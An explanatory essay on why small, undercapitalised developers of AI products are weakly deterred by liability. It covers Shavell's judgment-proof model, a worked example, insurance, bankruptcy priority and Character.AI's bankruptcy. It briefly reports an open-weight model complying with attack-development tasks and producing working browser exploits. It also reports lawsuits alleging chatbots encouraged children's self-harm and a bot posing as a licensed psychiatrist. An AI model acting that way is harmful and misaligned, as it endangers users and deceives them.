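# Deterring harm from small and undercapitalised developers of capable AI models

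## Small developers, powerful models and the limits of liability

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages or fines it may come to owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the examples of nightclub fires, oil spills and drugs with harmful side effects, any of which can cause losses greater than the business is worth. AI has added a new kind of case, because a small developer, meaning a company with few assets that adapts a capable AI model or builds a product on one, can now reach thousands of people with a system that another company created. If the product does serious harm, the losses may be many times what the developer owns, and a company with so little to lose has less reason to prevent them.

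### From supplier to user

The chain begins with a supplier, the company that makes a general-purpose model (the base model) and releases it or sells access to it. Training determines most of what the base model can do, and the supplier usually also trains it to refuse some requests. A supplier that runs the model on its own computers can add protection around it, such as filters that screen questions and answers, and can cut off customers who abuse the service. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls the trained refusals model-level safeguards and the surrounding protection system-level safeguards in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

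The supplier of an open-weight model gives up most of this control, because anyone can download, run and modify the model's trained parameters, or weights. Whoever runs the model decides which filters to put around it, if any. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, no laboratory can enforce a guardrail once the weights are public.

The small developer writes the standing instructions that the model follows, connects the model to data and to tools such as e-mail or a payment system, and chooses whom to sell to and for what purpose. It may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change what it does, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

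Users have the least influence. They choose what to ask, what information to supply and whether to act on the answer. But a user can get harmful help from a model that nobody has tampered with. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack on a piece of software. A developer that builds on GLM-5.2 inherits that gap in its refusals and must decide whether to spend money closing it.

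### What it costs to put a capable model to use

A small fine-tuning job costs about as much as a restaurant meal. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, calculated the cost of several jobs on Tinker, a fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines. (Huynh writes for Beam, which rents out computing power and so competes with Tinker.) In July 2026, training a small model on 50 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, cost $20. That much text covers roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examples, with a few passes over each. Training a model with 397 billion parameters on the same amount of text cost $300. The developer can then export the fine-tuned model and run it anywhere.

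The strongest open-weight models cost more to adapt, but the cost is still very small for a business. At the end of November 2026, Together AI, another hosting company, charged $40 per million tokens to fine-tune GLM-5.2, with a minimum charge of $60. A job of 50 million tokens would therefore cost $2,000. Developers do not need any standing in the industry to get access. In its *Tinker* announcement, Thinking Machines invited everyone to sign up and offered models including one with a trillion parameters.

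Many products involve no fine-tuning. Together AI charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, so a question of 2,000 tokens with an answer of 500 costs about half a cent. These prices exclude the labour of preparing data and of testing the product before release, but a careless developer can skip the testing.

The makers of closed models may be withdrawing from the fine-tuning business. According to *OpenAI Fine-tuning vs Predibase Pricing* (2026), a page on the price-comparison site Costbench, OpenAI began winding down its self-serve fine-tuning in May. If others do the same, developers who want to fine-tune will have to use open-weight models, over which suppliers have the least control.

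Those models trail the best closed ones by four to ten months, depending on who measures and how. The research group Epoch AI put the average gap at four months for the period since January 2026. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of the previous December, a lag of six months. Earlier in the year, CAISI had placed another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, eight months behind. The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions but only four to six on public ones, where developers can see the questions in advance. The most flattering result for open models appears in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), which reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had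 tied with a leading OpenAI model on a public ranking of text models.

A lag of several months offers little protection, because a model can do damage without being the best in the world. In hacking, where the danger to outsiders is clearest, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models, down from six to ten months for earlier ones. Epoch AI's index of its findings, *Open-weight models*, lists an October 2026 experiment on the period between when a security fix is published and when it reaches users' machines. In it, GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

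Very small firms are already finding customers. Fortune (2026) described Fathom AI, an Austin company with three people and 12 AI agents that sells sales software to the medical aesthetics industry. The founders put in $300, and within 12 weeks the firm had an estimated $300,000 in annual recurring revenue. *These AI startups are making millions with tiny teams* (McIntyre, 2026) described a nine-person Canadian firm with seven-figure recurring revenue. *How AI is powering the next wave of micro-SaaS entrepreneurs* (Jones, 2026) described founders who work alone and launch software products within weeks.

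The most famous example, and the most doubtful, is Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online. It took in $401 million in its first full year from 250,000 customers with a staff of two, according to New York Times reporting relayed in PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here*. PYMNTS's *The Weekender* reports that its founder started with $20,000 and about a dozen AI tools. The research firm Forrester warned in *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* that the story looks less promising on closer inspection. Medvi is more a pharmacy business run with AI than a seller of AI products. At its reported margin of 16.2%, it earned about $65 million, so a firm with very few staff can still have substantial assets. The number of customers is more instructive, because a firm whose product made the same $100 mistake for each of 250,000 customers would owe $25 million.

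Journalists choose such firms because they are unusual, and the stories do not show how many small developers there are or what a typical one owns. Broader evidence weakly supports the same conclusion. *AI-native companies are testing a leaner model of scale* (Teo, 2026) cites research on more than 2,900 startups in which companies built around AI tended to have smaller workforces and fewer layers of management. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) observes that providers of AI legal advice are often young companies with limited funds that can nonetheless serve thousands of users cheaply. Their assets might not cover even a fraction of the damage from a systematic error.

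### How liability deters

The standard account of how penalties work starts from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker, an economist, argued that a person commits an offence when he expects to gain more from it than from spending his time and money in other ways, without assuming that offenders differ from other people in their basic motives. The person's calculation includes the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment. Becker looked for the level of enforcement and punishment that minimises society's total loss, including the cost of police and courts, rather than the level that would stop every offence.

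For accidents, if we ignore the cost of enforcement, this reasoning implies a rule of optimal deterrence: a firm behaves well when its expected penalty equals the harm it expects to cause. Expected harm is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability, so a product with a one-in-a-hundred chance of doing $100,000 of damage has an expected harm of $1,000. A firm that must pay for any damage it does has reason to spend up to $1,000 to remove that risk, but no more, which is also the right amount for society as a whole. If only half of such cases reach court, the penalty in those cases must double to $200,000 for the firm's expected penalty to remain $1,000.

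Courts apply one of two main rules to decide when a firm must pay for harm it causes. Under strict liability, the firm pays however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Care means the money or effort a firm puts into making harm less likely or less severe. For a small developer, that might be testing, filters or a person who reads complaints.

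How much care a developer takes is a separate matter from the activity decision, which is whether to run a risky business at all and on what scale. A developer may test its medical chatbot thoroughly and still be wrong to offer it, because the remaining harm outweighs the benefit. Strict liability makes the developer pay for that harm. Under the negligence rule, a firm that has taken the required care owes nothing, so victims bear the harm and even a rich firm may do too much of something dangerous.

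### When the harm exceeds the assets

All of this assumes the firm can pay. Shavell gives the example of an injurer with assets of $30,000 who faces liability of $100,000. He treats the accident as if it would cost $30,000, because that is all he can lose.

Suppose an injurer with $30,000 has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing $100,000 of harm. The expected harm is $1,000, but he expects to lose only $300. A $500 precaution that removed the danger entirely would save society $1,000, but it would save him only $300, so he will not take it. A court cannot fix this by awarding more, because a $200,000 judgment takes the same $30,000 from him as a $100,000 one. If half the cases never reach a court, his expected loss falls to $150.

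Limited assets can also distort a firm's decision about whether to undertake an activity at all. Shavell imagines an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions. The utility may build a plant it should not build, and may then spend too little on running it safely. He found that the shortage of care is less severe under the negligence rule, because proper care frees the firm from liability altogether, whereas under strict liability it only makes liability less likely. If the firm's assets are low enough, however, it takes no more care under negligence than under strict liability.

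Limited liability makes the problem worse because a company's shareholders can, as a rule, lose only what they invested in it. When Shavell wrote, American states typically let people set up a company without any minimum capital. One of the remedies he discussed was piercing the corporate veil, an exception that lets courts make shareholders pay. Abolishing limited liability would solve only part of the problem, because a founder who is personally liable and owns $30,000 has no more to lose than a company that owns $30,000.

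### Customers, strangers and giant laboratories

Who suffers the harm affects what else might restrain the firm. Customers deal with the developer, so if they understand the risk, they can pay less, ask for proof of insurance or go elsewhere. Losing sales in this way gives the developer a motive for care that does not depend on the courts. Amir and colleagues explain that this motive is weak in their field because people who cannot afford a lawyer and turn to an AI service instead are badly placed to judge its advice. They are just as badly placed to sue over it, and many providers include broad liability waivers in their terms of service.

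Third parties have no dealings with the developer. If someone uses an AI product to help attack a computer, the computer's owner never saw the product's price or terms and could not have avoided the harm by refusing to buy it. The developer loses no sales from the harm unless its customers care about strangers. Liability and regulation are therefore the main protection for third parties, so a firm's inability to pay is more serious when the victims are outsiders than when they are informed buyers.

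Very large laboratories can be judgment-proof too, but only when losses run to many billions of dollars, as with the utility's nuclear plant. CAISI puts the market value of Z.ai, the supplier of GLM-5.2, at $65 billion in July 2026. Market value is not cash in hand, but it indicates how much the owners stand to lose. A $100 mistake affecting each of 250,000 customers would cost $25 million, less than 0.05 per cent of that value. A company of that size has reason to take ordinary lawsuits seriously.

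A small developer's assets fall short even for ordinary accidents, such as a run of bad legal advice or a leak of customer records. These harms are far more frequent than catastrophes, so insurers and regulators have a better chance of estimating their probability. An insurance policy or a bond of a few million dollars could cover many of them, though a policy of that size would make no real difference in a catastrophe. A small developer also usually builds on a base model from a much richer company. The law could make that supplier pay part of the damages, an option that doesn't exist for a giant laboratory that makes its own models.

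## Calculating how far liability falls short

Comparing what a risk costs society with what it costs the firm that creates it shows how much limited assets weaken liability. Shavell (2005) formalises this comparison in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. A firm with assets y spends x on care, and an accident, which has probability p(x), does harm h. Each extra dollar spent on care makes an accident less likely, but by less than the dollar before.

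Society bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so the best level of care is the one that minimises

x + p(x)h.

Under strict liability the firm owes h after an accident, but it cannot pay more than y. It therefore minimises

x + p(x)min(y, h),

where min(y, h) is the smaller of the two amounts. If the firm's assets at least equal the harm, the two sums are the same and the firm's best choice is also society's. If its assets are smaller, it makes two errors.

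One error is that the firm takes too little care. Society gains from more care until the last dollar spent prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, or −p′(x)h = 1, where h is the harm and p′(x) is the change in its probability from spending one more dollar on care. The firm stops when the last dollar saves it one dollar in expected payments, or −p′(x)y = 1, where y is the firm's assets. If its assets are one-fortieth of the harm, it will refuse any precaution that prevents less than $40 of expected harm per dollar.

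The other error is too much activity. Let g be the firm's gain from the business and x* the best level of care. Society benefits from the business only if g is at least x* + p(x*)h. The firm compares g with its own, smaller sum, so it may go ahead when it should not. The errors compound because a firm that takes too little care makes its activity more dangerous. In his 1986 paper, Shavell proved that under strict liability a firm with very low assets takes no care at all, and that above some threshold a firm's care rises with its assets.

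### An invented firm

A hypothetical small developer fine-tunes an open-weight model into an agent that finds and repairs software faults. The firm has $5m in assets and earns $2m a year, after ordinary running costs but before any spending on precautions or damages. Its owners withdraw these earnings each year, so the assets stay at $5m. Each year the agent has a 1% chance of causing an accident that could do $200m of damage to computer systems whose owners have never dealt with the firm. For $0.3m a year, the firm could restrict what the agent may do and pay someone to monitor it, which would cut the chance of an accident to 0.5%.

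| Yearly figures | Without care | With care |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | $0 | $300,000 |
| Probability of an accident | 1% | 0.5% |
| Expected harm | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total cost to society | $2,000,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Damages the firm expects to pay | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Total cost to the firm | $50,000 | $325,000 |

Care cuts the expected harm to society from $2m to $1m a year. It saves the firm only $25,000 a year, because it lowers the firm's chance of losing its $5m by half a percentage point. Care costs $300,000, so the firm skips it. The firm then expects to pay $50,000 a year, or 2.5% of the expected harm, and strangers bear the other $1.95m.

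If the firm took care, its business would cost society $1.3m a year and bring in $2m, leaving a surplus of $0.7m. Without care, the cost would rise to $2m, leaving no surplus. These figures include only the firm's gain and exclude any benefit to customers beyond the price they pay.

The firm would also stay in business for any gain above $50,000. If it gained $1m a year, it would keep operating even though the business would do more harm than good however carefully the firm ran it. With a gain between $1.3m and $2m, the business would benefit society only if someone could get the firm to take care.

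Under strict liability, the firm would need $60m at stake, 12 times what it has, before it had a financial reason to take the precaution voluntarily. The precaution costs $300,000 and reduces the firm's expected loss by 0.5% of whatever it has at stake, and 0.5% of $60m is $300,000. The firm does not need the full $200m at stake because the precaution prevents more than $3 of expected harm for each dollar spent. A precaution that prevented only slightly more harm than it cost would require almost the full amount.

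### Why negligence needs less at stake

Under the negligence rule the threshold falls to $30m. Taking the required care removes the whole 1% risk of paying, whereas under strict liability it removes only half. For a firm with $30m, removing the whole risk saves an expected $300,000. Summers was the first to analyse negligence as a corrective for firms that cannot pay, in *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983). Shavell proved more generally that under negligence, firms begin to take efficient care at a level of assets that is below the harm they might cause and at which they would take too little care under strict liability.

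This does not help the hypothetical firm, because 1% of $5m is only $50,000. A negligence rule also leaves the activity error uncorrected. A firm with $30m would pay only for care, so it would operate for any gain above $0.3m, even though operating benefits society only if the gain exceeds $1.3m.

The lower threshold depends on how courts treat causation. In the simple model, a careless firm pays for every accident it has. In practice, it may argue that an accident would have happened even if it had taken care. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, showed that this defence can cancel the advantage of a negligence rule. Half of the invented firm's accidents would happen despite care. If courts could identify them and excuse the firm, its chance of having to pay when careless would fall from 1% to 0.5%, and the threshold would return to $60m. With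 AI products, courts may struggle to tell which accidents care would have prevented, so the outcome depends heavily on which side has to prove it.

Courts could also require less care. Ganuza and Gomez (2003), in *Optimal Negligence Rule Under Limited Liability*, found that a lower legal standard can make a poor firm more careful. If the law requires $300,000 of care, the invented firm prefers to do nothing and risk its $5m. If the law required $45,000 of care, the firm would comply to avoid an expected loss of $50,000. In one of their worked examples, a firm will meet the full standard only if its assets exceed about 37% of the harm, and below that a lower standard leads it to take more care. This approach has the drawback of demanding less care from the firms least able to pay for the damage they do. Courts would also need to know each firm's assets.

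### Why the firm will not insure

Insurance could cover the shortfall, but a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. Shavell explained this with the example of an injurer who has $30,000 and may cause $100,000 of harm. If he buys full cover, seven-tenths of his premium pays for the $70,000 of liability he would not otherwise bear.

The invented firm would get an even worse deal. If it takes no care, full cover of $200m costs $2m a year at a fair price (one equal to the expected claims). Only $50,000 of that replaces losses the firm would otherwise bear. An insurer that could verify the firm's care would charge $1m, but the firm's yearly cost, including the care, would still rise from $50,000 to $1.3m.

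Shavell proved that a risk-neutral firm, one that cares only about its average result, buys no cover if its assets are less than the harm. A risk-averse owner will pay for certainty, but he too buys nothing if his assets are below a critical level, which can be high. Suppose an owner's satisfaction rises with the square root of his wealth, a common way to represent moderate risk aversion, and he faces a fixed 1% chance of causing $200m of harm. He will not insure until he owns about $100m. Under the negligence rule, neither buys cover, because taking care is a cheaper way to escape liability.

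Firms do buy liability insurance, partly because their customers insist on it. Trout (2025), who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, writes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that general liability and cyber policies are practically a prerequisite for AI developers that want to sell to large businesses. But customers ask for cover that protects themselves, and have no particular reason to demand $200m of cover for harm to strangers.

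How compulsory insurance would change the firm's choice depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell found that compulsory full cover leads to efficient care if insurers can observe care and set premiums accordingly, but that a fully insured firm takes no care if they cannot. Banning liability insurance can strengthen the motive for care where insurers could not have observed it, but removes a source of good incentives where they could.

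### When care uses up the firm's money

Shavell's model treats care as effort, like a driver's attention, which does not reduce the firm's assets. The invented firm would pay for its care in cash, which would leave less for victims to claim. Beard (1990) showed in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* that such a firm may take too much care as well as too little.

Miceli and Segerson (2002) give a simple derivation in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*. A firm with assets y that spends x on care has y − x left to lose, so it minimises x + p(x)(y − x), where p(x) is the probability of an accident. Each extra dollar spent on care reduces what the firm would pay after an accident by a dollar, so the expected cost of that dollar to the firm is only 1 − p. Limited assets therefore subsidise care at the victims' expense.

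When accidents are likely, the subsidy can be large. Suppose a firm with $9m has a 90% chance of causing $10m of harm, and could cut that chance to 50% by spending $4.5m. The precaution is not worthwhile for society, because it costs $4.5m and prevents only $4m of expected harm. But the firm takes it, because doing so reduces its expected loss from $8.1m to $6.75m. The lower figure is the $4.5m it spends plus a 50% chance of losing the $4.5m it has left.

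Shavell pointed out that the subsidy almost disappears when accidents are rare. For the invented firm, it is worth $1,500 a year, or 0.5% of $300,000, and lowers the strict-liability threshold from $60m to $59.7m. Beard's result is a serious objection to the claim that poor firms always take too little care, but it makes no practical difference to a firm with a 1% risk of disaster.

### Care that limits the damage

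So far, care has made an accident less likely but no smaller. Much of what an AI developer can do instead limits the size of an accident. A cap on how many machines an agent can change in an hour, or a backup that lets someone undo its work, may not prevent the first mistake but can stop it spreading. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, found that a firm with limited assets takes either the right amount of this kind of care or none.

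Suppose the invented firm's $300,000 bought a system that left the probability of an accident at 1% but halved the damage, from $200m to $100m. Society would again save $1m a year, but the firm would save nothing, because it loses its $5m either way. Only a firm that expects to remain solvent benefits from reducing the damage. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest's formula for the assets a firm needs for this kind of care to be worthwhile is h(x*) + x*/p, where h(x*) is the harm that remains after care, x* is the cost of care and p is the probability of an accident. Here the threshold is $100m + $30m = $130m, more than twice the threshold for care that makes accidents less likely. Under negligence the threshold is still $30m, because a firm that complies is free from liability whatever kind of care the law demands.

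Some precautions, such as driving more slowly, reduce both the chance of an accident and the harm it does. A poor firm takes some of this kind of care, but not enough. Other precautions do only one or the other, and a firm can buy them separately. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest give the example of a shipowner who can buy navigation equipment, which prevents wrecks, and lifeboats, which save people after one. An owner with middling assets may buy too much navigation equipment and no lifeboats, because a wreck without lifeboats would cost him everything he has. Similarly, an AI developer might test its product heavily before release and spend nothing on the means to halt it afterwards. A regulator therefore cannot infer from careful testing that the firm has also limited the possible damage.

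A firm that escapes lawsuits behaves differently from one that cannot pay. If courts hold a rich firm liable in only half of cases, it still saves an average of 50 cents for each dollar it cuts from the damage. With $200m in assets, the invented firm would buy either precaution if it expected to be held liable in more than 30% of accidents. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan drew this distinction because earlier writers had treated the two problems as one.

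### Customers, reputation and future profits

In the basic model, a firm worries only about losing its current assets. Trout calls this simplistic, and owners might fear losing several other things.

One is customers. If the $200m of harm fell on informed buyers instead of strangers, they would pay up to $975,000 a year more for a careful product, which is the part of the reduction in expected harm that the firm's assets would not cover. The firm would take care even if buyers noticed only 30% of the difference. But the invented firm's victims are strangers, and its customers may never learn of the risk. Trout also reports research in which reputation restrains firms less as competitors grow more numerous and their products more alike, as is the case for small developers that build similar products on the same base model.

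Owners may also fear losing the business itself. In a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric, which Trout summarises, owners of an insolvent firm lose its future profits as well as its present assets. If the invented firm's owners discount the future at 10% a year, a permanent gain of $2m a year is worth $20m to them today. Together with the assets, they have up to $25m at stake. Care is then worth up to $125,000 a year to them under strict liability and $250,000 under negligence. Both sums are below $300,000, though the second is close, and care might be worth more than $300,000 to the owners of a firm that expected to grow fast.

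The prospect of losing future profits may not give many small developers enough reason to take care. A founder who can start another company with the same open-weight model does not lose the whole value of the old one when it fails. Fear of failure can also reduce care. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, a firm that is more likely to fail through poor sales than through a lawsuit takes even less care than its limited assets would predict, because spending on safety brings it closer to ordinary bankruptcy. Many startups are in that position. Their managers may also have short horizons. A manager who expects to leave in three years has only a 3% chance of being there when a one-in-a-hundred-years accident happens.

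Owners also may not know the probability of harm. Trout cites research showing that people often treat very small probabilities as zero, and he expects overconfidence to be common in young industries with many startups. Rich firms can make these mistakes too. If the hypothetical firm had $200m but its founders thought that care would lower the risk by only 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, they would value that care at $200,000 and skip it. Having more money at stake would not fix this problem, but an insurer's premium or a safety rule might.

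Trout concludes that, for the largest AI laboratories, competition and biases of this kind matter more than a shortage of assets. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. The argument is weaker for small developers, whose owners have far less to lose and whose assets fall much further short of the harm they could cause. Trout expects insurance to reduce the problem reliably among smaller firms.

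### Estimating the figures for a real firm

To apply the model to a real developer, an assessor needs estimates of h, y and p. The natural starting point for the harm, h, is how many people or machines the product can affect at once, the most harm it can do to each, and how long a fault would run before someone stopped it. The assessor can get much of this from records of the product's permissions, transaction limits and customer numbers. The assessor should keep total harm separate from the damages a court would award. Trout notes, for example, that developers are unlikely to be liable for some harms that arise when many AI agents interact, because the cause is hard to trace.

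Using only the average harm is a mistake, because a firm with assets equal to the average may still be unable to pay for a large accident. Suppose nine accidents in ten do $2m of damage and one in ten does $1,982m, for an average of $200m. A firm with $200m in assets would pay $2m after each small accident and $200m after a large one, an average of $21.8m, or 11% of the harm. The invented firm, with $5m in assets, would pay an average of only $2.3m. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest suggest that courts could award the average harm after every accident. This would restore the right incentive to prevent accidents for a firm with $200m, but it would also remove any reason to keep accidents small. The invented firm would lose its $5m each time.

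The balance sheet gives only a first estimate of the assets, y. According to Trout, AI startups own mostly intangible things, such as algorithms and brands, and depend on the knowledge of staff who can leave. Little of this may survive a default. Owners can also move money out of reach. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) analyses entrepreneurs who finance a risky business with senior debt, which lenders collect before accident victims do, and concludes that they will take on more of it than is good for society. Victims may therefore be able to collect much less than y. Owners may fear losing more than y, because they would also lose future profits. An assessor studying incentives should use the amount owners fear losing.

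A rough figure for y is often enough. Under strict liability, care is worth $5,000 to the invented firm if it has $1m at stake and $50,000 if it has $10m at stake, both far less than the cost of care.

The least reliable estimates are those of the probability, p, and especially of how far taking care would lower it. Past accidents are little help in estimating either. If an assessor watched 100 similar firms for a year, the chance of seeing no accident would be 37% if each firm's yearly risk were 1% and 61% if it were 0.5%, so the assessor could hardly use a clean record to tell careful firms from careless ones. Collecting data for longer does not solve the problem when developers replace their models every few months.

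The alternative is to estimate the probability by multiplying its parts. The invented firm's agent might do 20,000 jobs a year, stray outside its permitted systems in one job in 10,000, and cause a disaster in one in 200 of those cases, which gives 1% a year. Tests can help with the middle figure, but they rarely settle the others. For instance, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten attack-development tasks. That shows how the model responds to such requests, but not how often people will make them or what damage would follow. If each of the three figures is wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 27.

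This uncertainty matters more for judging whether the firm should operate than for judging whether it will take enough care. Suppose care halves the probability and the invented firm's other figures stay the same. Care is worth its cost to society if the probability without care is above 0.3%, but the firm will take care only if that probability exceeds 12% under strict liability or 6% under negligence. The firm should not operate at all if the probability without care is above 1.7%, because its gain of $2m would then not cover the cost to society even with care. An assessor who knows only that the probability lies between 0.5% and 5% can therefore be confident that the firm will take too little care, but cannot tell whether it should operate.

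## Finding out what victims could collect

A start-up's valuation is the price of its newest shares multiplied by the number of shares in existence. It reflects what a few investors thought the company's future profits might be worth, and a court can seize very little of it. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters, was valued at $1bn in 2023 after a funding round that raised $150m, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The company spent $13.8m a month on computing in 2024, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which cites 404 Media's reporting on the chief executive's declaration to the court. That is about $166m over the year, more than the round raised.

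An accident makes matters worse by destroying the expected profits behind the valuation just as victims begin to claim. What remains may be hard to sell. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) points out that AI companies often use models, data and software under licence, and a buyer may need the licensors' consent. A developer that starts from an open-weight model has less of a licensing problem, but a buyer can download the same model and will pay only for what the developer added. The invented firm's fine-tuning might cost a few thousand dollars to repeat, and its weights would fetch little without the firm's data, customers and staff.

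### How a US bankruptcy divides the money

Filing for bankruptcy immediately halts most lawsuits against a company. This automatic stay prevents the first victim to win a judgment from taking all the company's assets before other victims reach court. Someone with a pending case must file a claim in the bankruptcy or ask the judge for permission to continue the lawsuit. A state attorney general can usually continue a suit to enforce safety or consumer law, but must collect any money through the bankruptcy, like other creditors. The stay ordinarily protects only the company, so victims can still sue its founders or its supplier if they have grounds.

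Secured lenders collect first. They have a right to particular assets if the company fails to repay, and lenders to start-ups often insist on a right to everything the company owns, including its bank accounts and code. Several lenders can hold ranked claims on the same assets. Bondoro's *Conscious Content Media*, a summary of a software firm's bankruptcy, describes loans with third, fourth and fifth claims on all the firm's assets, some made by managers and existing shareholders. The firm reported assets of at least $100m but, as Bondoro notes from the filing, expected to have nothing left for unsecured creditors after paying the costs of the case. US states keep public registers of most secured loans to businesses, so an assessor can cheaply check whether a developer has pledged its assets.

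The costs of the bankruptcy are paid next, after secured debt but before everything else the company owed when it filed. They include lawyers' and bankers' fees and the bills for keeping the business running. Some unpaid wages and taxes follow.

People the company has injured normally come after all of these, as unsecured creditors. They share whatever is left with landlords, cloud-computing providers and customers awaiting refunds, and each receives the same fraction of what they are owed. Congress has given priority to people hurt by drunk drivers, but not by defective products. In a liquidation, fines and punitive damages rank behind ordinary unsecured claims, so a regulator's penalty does not usually reduce what victims receive. Shareholders rank last. A federal district court, not the bankruptcy judge, decides what an injury claim is worth, which can take years.

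Suppose the invented firm borrowed $1.5m of its $5m from a lender with a claim on all its assets. After the $200m accident, its software and customer contracts sell for $2m less than their value in the accounts.

| | Amount | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Assets in the accounts | | $5.0m |
| Value lost in the sale | $2.0m | $3.0m |
| Secured lender | $1.5m | $1.5m |
| Costs of the bankruptcy | $0.5m | $1.0m |
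| Wages and taxes with priority | $0.1m | $0.9m |

If the firm also owes $1m to its cloud provider and other suppliers, unsecured claims total $201m and each creditor gets less than half a cent on the dollar. The victims receive about $0.9m between them, although the accounts showed $5m.

The items in the table affect compensation and deterrence differently. Victims don't receive the $2m lost in the sale or the $0.5m in costs, but the owners still lose that money, so they fear losing it just as much as if it went to victims. The $1.5m loan, however, was the lender's money, so the owners don't stand to lose it. They have only $3.5m of their own at stake, so care is worth $17,500 a year to them instead of $25,000.

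Liability insurance can pay victims even when the company cannot. The bankrupt company owns the policy, but the money under it usually goes only to people with claims it covers, not to lenders or suppliers. Victims often ask the judge to lift the stay on lawsuits just enough to let them establish the company's liability and collect from the insurer. An assessor should therefore read the policy as well as the balance sheet. Many policies count legal defence costs against the limit, so a $1m policy may leave much less than $1m for victims. If the insurer is a captive, meaning that the firm itself owns it, it can pay only what its own assets cover.

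Finally, the company can sell its assets free of old claims under section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code. The claims attach to the sale money instead, so victims can collect only from that money, even if the business later prospers under its new owner. This arrangement also helps victims, because a buyer that had to take on unknown lawsuits would pay less or walk away. However, in 2016 a federal appeals court allowed some owners of General Motors cars with faulty ignition switches to sue the company that had bought GM's business, because the old GM had known about the defect and had not given them proper notice of the sale.

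### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI is the best-documented case so far of an AI company entering bankruptcy with injury claims against it. It had about 70 staff in 2025, more than most small developers, but by the end it worked much as they do. According to Bot Mutiny, its chief executive told the court that it had cut costs by training open-weight models further instead of developing its own.

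Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. In August 2024 Google hired them back and licensed the company's technology without buying it (McKim, 2026, *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*). The Wall Street Journal reported that Google paid about $2.7bn and that Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from his stake. The Information reported that investors would receive about two and a half times what their shares were worth in the 2023 funding round. If those figures are right, most of Google's money went to shareholders and only a small part could have stayed in the company.

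Two months later Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, filed the first of the lawsuits over a child's death, blaming the service for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, in February 2024. Other families followed and accused the platform of showing their children sexual content or encouraging self-harm, suicide or violence. Some of the families, including Garcia, also sued Google, which failed to get her claims against it dismissed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, without publishing the amounts.

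State governments also sued. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names Shazeer and De Freitas personally as defendants, along with the company. Pennsylvania sued in May 2026 over a bot that presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*. Both states are on the company's list of its 20 largest unsecured creditors.

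Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. CNN reported that it declared assets of $50m to $100m, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50m.

The lawsuits alone do not explain the failure. In a court application the next day, the company blamed high costs as well as potential liabilities from litigation and regulators' demands. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes the chief executive giving similar reasons. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company called its legal costs a contributing factor but considered the business unsustainable even without them. The accounts support this. In the first eight months of 2026, the company spent an average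 of $7m a month on computing alone, while its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3m. In August it was losing $8m to $9m a month.

The lawsuits reduced the price the company could fetch. Its investment banker, Adam Dunayer, told the court that another bank had approached about 28 possible buyers starting in August 2025 and received one proposal, which did not lead to a sale. Those buyers liked the product and its users but thought the litigation and regulatory risks were too great. Liability can therefore shrink the assets that are supposed to pay for it, and an assessor who values a developer's business as if no accident had happened will overestimate what victims can collect. Dunayer had reason to stress how hard the company was to sell, because he was asking the judge to approve a short auction.

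Disney made the opening bid, offering $20m for a non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology and for certain legal claims that the company held. It had paid $7.5m of this before the bankruptcy. It had also hired most of the staff, including Karandeep Anand, the previous chief executive. *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026) relays a Wired report that Disney had asked Character.AI to file for bankruptcy. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reproduces a court notice in which the company proposes to sell all or nearly all its assets free of liens and claims to the fullest extent that section 363 allows.

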